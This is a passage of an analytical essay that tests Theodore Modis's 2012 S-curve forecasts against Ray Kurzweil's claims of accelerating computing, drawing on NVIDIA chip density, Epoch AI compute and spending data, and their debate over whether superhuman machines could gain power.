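Burg and Ausubel also wrote that density had grown linearly for the past decade, by similar amounts each year instead of similar percentages. NVIDIA's chips fit this quite well from 2017 to 2024, gaining roughly 13 to 18 million transistors per square millimetre a year. The gain jumped to more than 40 million a year between Blackwell and Rubin, partly because NVIDIA was catching up after being unable to use the 3 nm process for Blackwell. One jump does not show that exponential growth has returned, but it is hard to reconcile with density being close to its ceiling.

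### Windows and the Internet

Two of Modis's other forecasts from 2012 did no better. Windows 8 came out in October 2012, Windows 10 in July 2015 and Windows 11 in October 2021. Windows 8 lasted less than three years, in line with the shortening lives he expected, but Windows 10 lasted more than six, longer than XP. By his own rule that the longest life marks the midpoint, Windows was only halfway through its growth in the late 2010s. Modis also wrote in the same chapter that product lives get longer as an industry matures, so he could have read either result as a sign of maturity. His Internet forecast was further off. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that collects these figures, estimates that about 6 billion people were online in 2025. Even if every American and EU resident was online, so were about 5.2 billion of the other 7.4 billion people, or 70%, more than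 twice his ceiling of 33%.

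## Can new kinds of hardware keep computing growing, and what does AI compute show?

Transistor counts exceeded Modis's ceilings, but Kurzweil never thought they should decide the argument. In his reply to Modis's 2012 chapter, published in the same book, he agreed that each technology follows an S-curve and noted that he had said so in five sections of *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that price-performance keeps growing. On his chart it rises through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Transistors took over when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. Moore's law describes only the last of the five technologies. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth and thought the changeover had already begun.

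He also complained that most of Modis's examples, such as car accidents and AIDS cases, had nothing to do with information technology. Internet use did, but he thought Modis should have counted bits rather than users, since the number of people doing anything is bound to level off. The objection is fair, but it lets Kurzweil dismiss any technology that stalls as just one of a series, so the measure that can prove him wrong is price-performance.

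Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a singularity, added a shorter reply. He defines the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, so the question is how much computation and software that takes, and whether progress will get that far. A ceiling on computing matters only if it is below the level required, and Vinge didn't estimate that level.

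### Curves inside a larger curve

In the chapter, Modis addressed the point about successive technologies by arguing that a series of S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, the envelope curve, which also levels off. The individual curves are biggest and longest near the middle of the envelope. He gave two examples from published work: chemists discovered the stable elements in four phases over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves.

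Both examples have an obvious ceiling, since nature has a fixed number of stable elements and Italy has limited room for track. Computing must have one too, because handling a bit of information takes some matter and energy. Kurzweil accepted this, but calculated that physics allowed a further improvement of trillions of times, about as much as computing had already achieved. He and Modis therefore agreed that there was a ceiling but disagreed about its height. Kurzweil's figure is an upper limit, since engineers may never find a way to reach it and customers may not pay for it.

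The table that Modis used for Windows converts the lifetime of the latest product into a position on the envelope.

| Lifetime relative to the longest | Share of ceiling reached, before the midpoint | Share of ceiling reached, after the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.41 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.17 | 3% | 97% |

Modis imagines a labourer who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The labourer can conclude that the technology has reached about 87% of its ceiling, but only if he already knows that the longest-lived product belongs to the past. Product lifetimes are just as short when a technology has reached only 13% of its ceiling.

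NVIDIA's chips are a good test of whether shorter product lifetimes show that a technology is running out. Volta lasted three years before Ampere replaced it, and each later generation has lasted about two. A drop to two-thirds of the longest lifetime would mean that the technology was about 70% exhausted by 2022 and could grow by only about another 40%. But the number of transistors per processor rose more than fourfold from Hopper in 2022 to Rubin in 2026. Product lifetimes can also shorten because customers are impatient or competitors are close.

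In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of three successive S-curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023. The curves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and the third levels off between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts a fourth. By allowing for a fourth curve, they concede Kurzweil's main point. Their count also measures how active the field is, not what the systems can do.

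Their results put AI at two contradictory points on the envelope. The third wave lasts only about 60% as long as the second, so by Modis's table AI would be nearly three-quarters exhausted. But the waves add about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, and steps that are still getting bigger would put AI in the first half of the envelope.

### Where the growth in AI compute comes from

A falling percentage growth rate would be a better sign of an approaching ceiling. The best current figures for AI come from the research group Epoch AI. The first two rows below are from its *Trends in AI* statistics, updated in November 2026, and the rest are from its separate analyses of chip prices and training runs.

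| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49 times | 2023–2025 |
| Speed of the chips in a training run | 1.41 times | Since 2018 |
| Number of chips in a training run | 1.69 times | Since 2018 |
| Length of a training run | 1.53 times | Since 2018 |

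Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth for the most notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Growth under Moore's law is only 1.4-fold a year.

Most of this growth came from higher spending rather than cheaper computing. If the computing power of the chips sold grows 2.5 times a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending grows about 1.7 times a year (2.5 / 1.49). The 90% interval for price-performance growth is 36% to 66%, which gives a range of 1.5 to 1.8 for spending. The calculation is approximate because the two figures cover slightly different years and Epoch AI measures chip sales in 8-bit operations, while its price-performance figure adjusts for the number of bits. But it agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of what customers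 paid, which add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, or 1.6 times as much.

Kurzweil asked people to measure price-performance, and an increase of 49% a year is impressive after decades of progress. But it is well below his doubling every year. Ten years at 49% gives a 54-fold improvement instead of a thousandfold one. Over a longer period, Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300, a chip from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which is also 49% a year. Kurzweil expected growth to speed up too, and these figures show little sign of that.

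His forecast for $1,000 of hardware missed by more. He expected it to perform 10^16 operations per second by 2020. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, assuming the chips run at peak speed and excluding the cost of the rest of the computer. Even after adjusting for inflation since 2005, that is less than a thirtieth of what he forecast. At the current rate, $1,000 won't buy that much until the mid-2030s.

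He was right that price-performance can keep growing after some of the older trends have slowed, but no sixth technology has replaced the fifth, the integrated circuit, which AI chips still use. Manufacturers stack memory chips and sometimes whole dies, but not yet individual transistors. Designers have made chips faster by specialising them. GPUs now contain circuits that mainly multiply grids of numbers, which is most of the work in a neural network. Neural networks also work with less precise arithmetic, so a chip can use numbers of 16 or 8 bits where scientific software needs 32 or 64, and do more operations with the same circuitry. Epoch AI finds that specialised circuits and shorter number formats together make chips about 6 to 13 times as fast as they are with standard 32-bit arithmetic. These two changes account for about half the improvement in chip speed since their introduction.

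The gains from using shorter numbers are limited. Going from 32 bits to one takes five halvings, and chips that use 8-bit numbers have already made two of them. Longer training runs have a limit too. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run will be overtaken by a shorter one that began after it. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. Its analysis of the largest models since 2020 found that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster.

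AI companies have so far added chips very quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. The H100 was NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023.

Chip sales also show how easily a slowdown in growth can mislead. The total computing power of new chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush to buy them, and then 2.5 times a year from 2024. The doubling time rose from under five months to nine. If sales had been following an S-curve, they could then have doubled only once more. Instead, quarterly sales kept doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips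 begin.

### Demand, money and power

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a tight supply of computing power, with the hourly price of renting a GPU up by about 30% this year. That price would be falling if people were losing interest in more computing power, as Modis expected. Customers are also paying for the results. The annualised revenue of the AI developer Anthropic rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Modis's comparison with cars was poor, because a driver can't use a car that goes at 500 miles an hour, whereas a company with more chips can train a better model or run more copies of the one it has.

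However, Colossus 2 is still some 3,000 times below his limit of 10^25 FLOP/s. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so Colossus 2 can do about 3 × 10^21. If the record kept doubling every seven months, a single site would pass the limit in about seven years, though with much less precise arithmetic than Modis had in mind. His reason for the limit has failed its first test, but demand could still disappear before computers reach it.

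Money looks like a nearer limit. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If that spending grew by a factor of 1.7 each year and world output stayed the same, spending would exceed world output in about nine years. Spending growth therefore has to slow well before the mid-2030s, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Price-performance could keep improving after that, but if it grew 49% a year while spending stayed flat, the computing power sold would also grow only 49% a year.

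The companies building AI computing capacity are running short of cash. Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash from their operations. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash by 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. All five companies remain profitable, so they can borrow or sell shares, but lenders and shareholders will want a return.

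The compute used for frontier training has also grown faster than the supply of chips, and it can't do so forever. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20% share and grow a third faster than the world total have about 80% after five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as total supply. To sustain growth of 4 times a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year.

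Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York. OpenAI's data centres alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. More efficient chips help, but no electricity grid triples its capacity in a year. Epoch AI still thinks current trends can continue until 2030.

These limits fit Modis's general picture better than his own argument about demand does. Growth that comes from spending has a ceiling, and one can roughly estimate that ceiling without fitting a curve. But AI compute has already grown by far more than the 14-fold rise that Modis did not find alarming in 2012.

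### From fast calculation to superhuman machines

Even unlimited computing power would not have worried Modis. In 2012 he wrote that singularitarians measure intelligence by speed of calculation, and that fast thinking is not enough. He observed that the most intelligent people are not usually the richest or most powerful. Superhuman machines would also need bodies, he argued, and humans would refuse to give them the power to take over. If the machines tried to study humans, they would first have to move around and gather resources, which he thought required the knowledge they were looking for. He concluded that they would pose no threat by the middle of the century, and said he would happily extend that reassurance to the year 2700.

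The argument about bodies proves too much, because human biologists also moved around and gathered resources for centuries before they understood how their own bodies worked. The comparison with clever people is also weak, because the differences between people are small and nobody can make a million copies of the cleverest one.

Kurzweil objected that Modis had ignored about a hundred pages on software in his book. He had called fast hardware necessary for human-level intelligence but not sufficient. To show that software improves too, he cited an example from Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is a single example, and probably a favourable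 one, but algorithms have since improved much faster than hardware in AI too. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of given ability about threefold each year, with a range of two to six.

The cost of using a model has fallen faster still. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance on a benchmark falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Chips that improve by 49% a year explain only a small part of even the lowest figure. Kurzweil was therefore right about how fast software would improve, although he expected the improvement to come from scanning the brain. Developers instead trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text, and found that more computation reliably produced better models. Because better hardware led to better software in this way, Kurzweil's curve was more relevant than Modis allowed.

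AI already does much more than fast arithmetic. In August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. None of this work required a body. It doesn't refute Modis's forecast about threats, which runs to at least mid-century, but it makes one of his reasons look doubtful, namely that people would hold back from giving machines too much power. The value of the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, has recently been doubling about every month. Writing code is not the same as taking power, but the people who build AI are clearly willing to delegate to it.

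### AI as a milestone

In 2022 Modis expected the next major milestone around 2033. By 2025 he was counting AI, dated 2023, as that milestone and ranking it with the Internet, the transistor and nuclear energy. For the new fit he dropped everything before humans tamed fire, which left 14 milestones drawn from 128 events. ChatGPT suggested 25 of those events, which he then checked and edited. He fitted the major events alone and then all of them, and the two fits gave a range of 2050 to 2052 for the next milestone. That milestone might combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

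Modis measures change by the time until the next milestone, so these dates imply that AI will change the world about as much as the Internet did. If AI speeds up research considerably, the next milestone should arrive much sooner than he predicts, and his curve will be wrong.

Modis does not fit a new curve to computing hardware in either paper, nor does he revisit the transistor ceilings that chips have since passed. The 2022 paper relies on the milestones, and the 2025 paper adds only world population and the baby boom.
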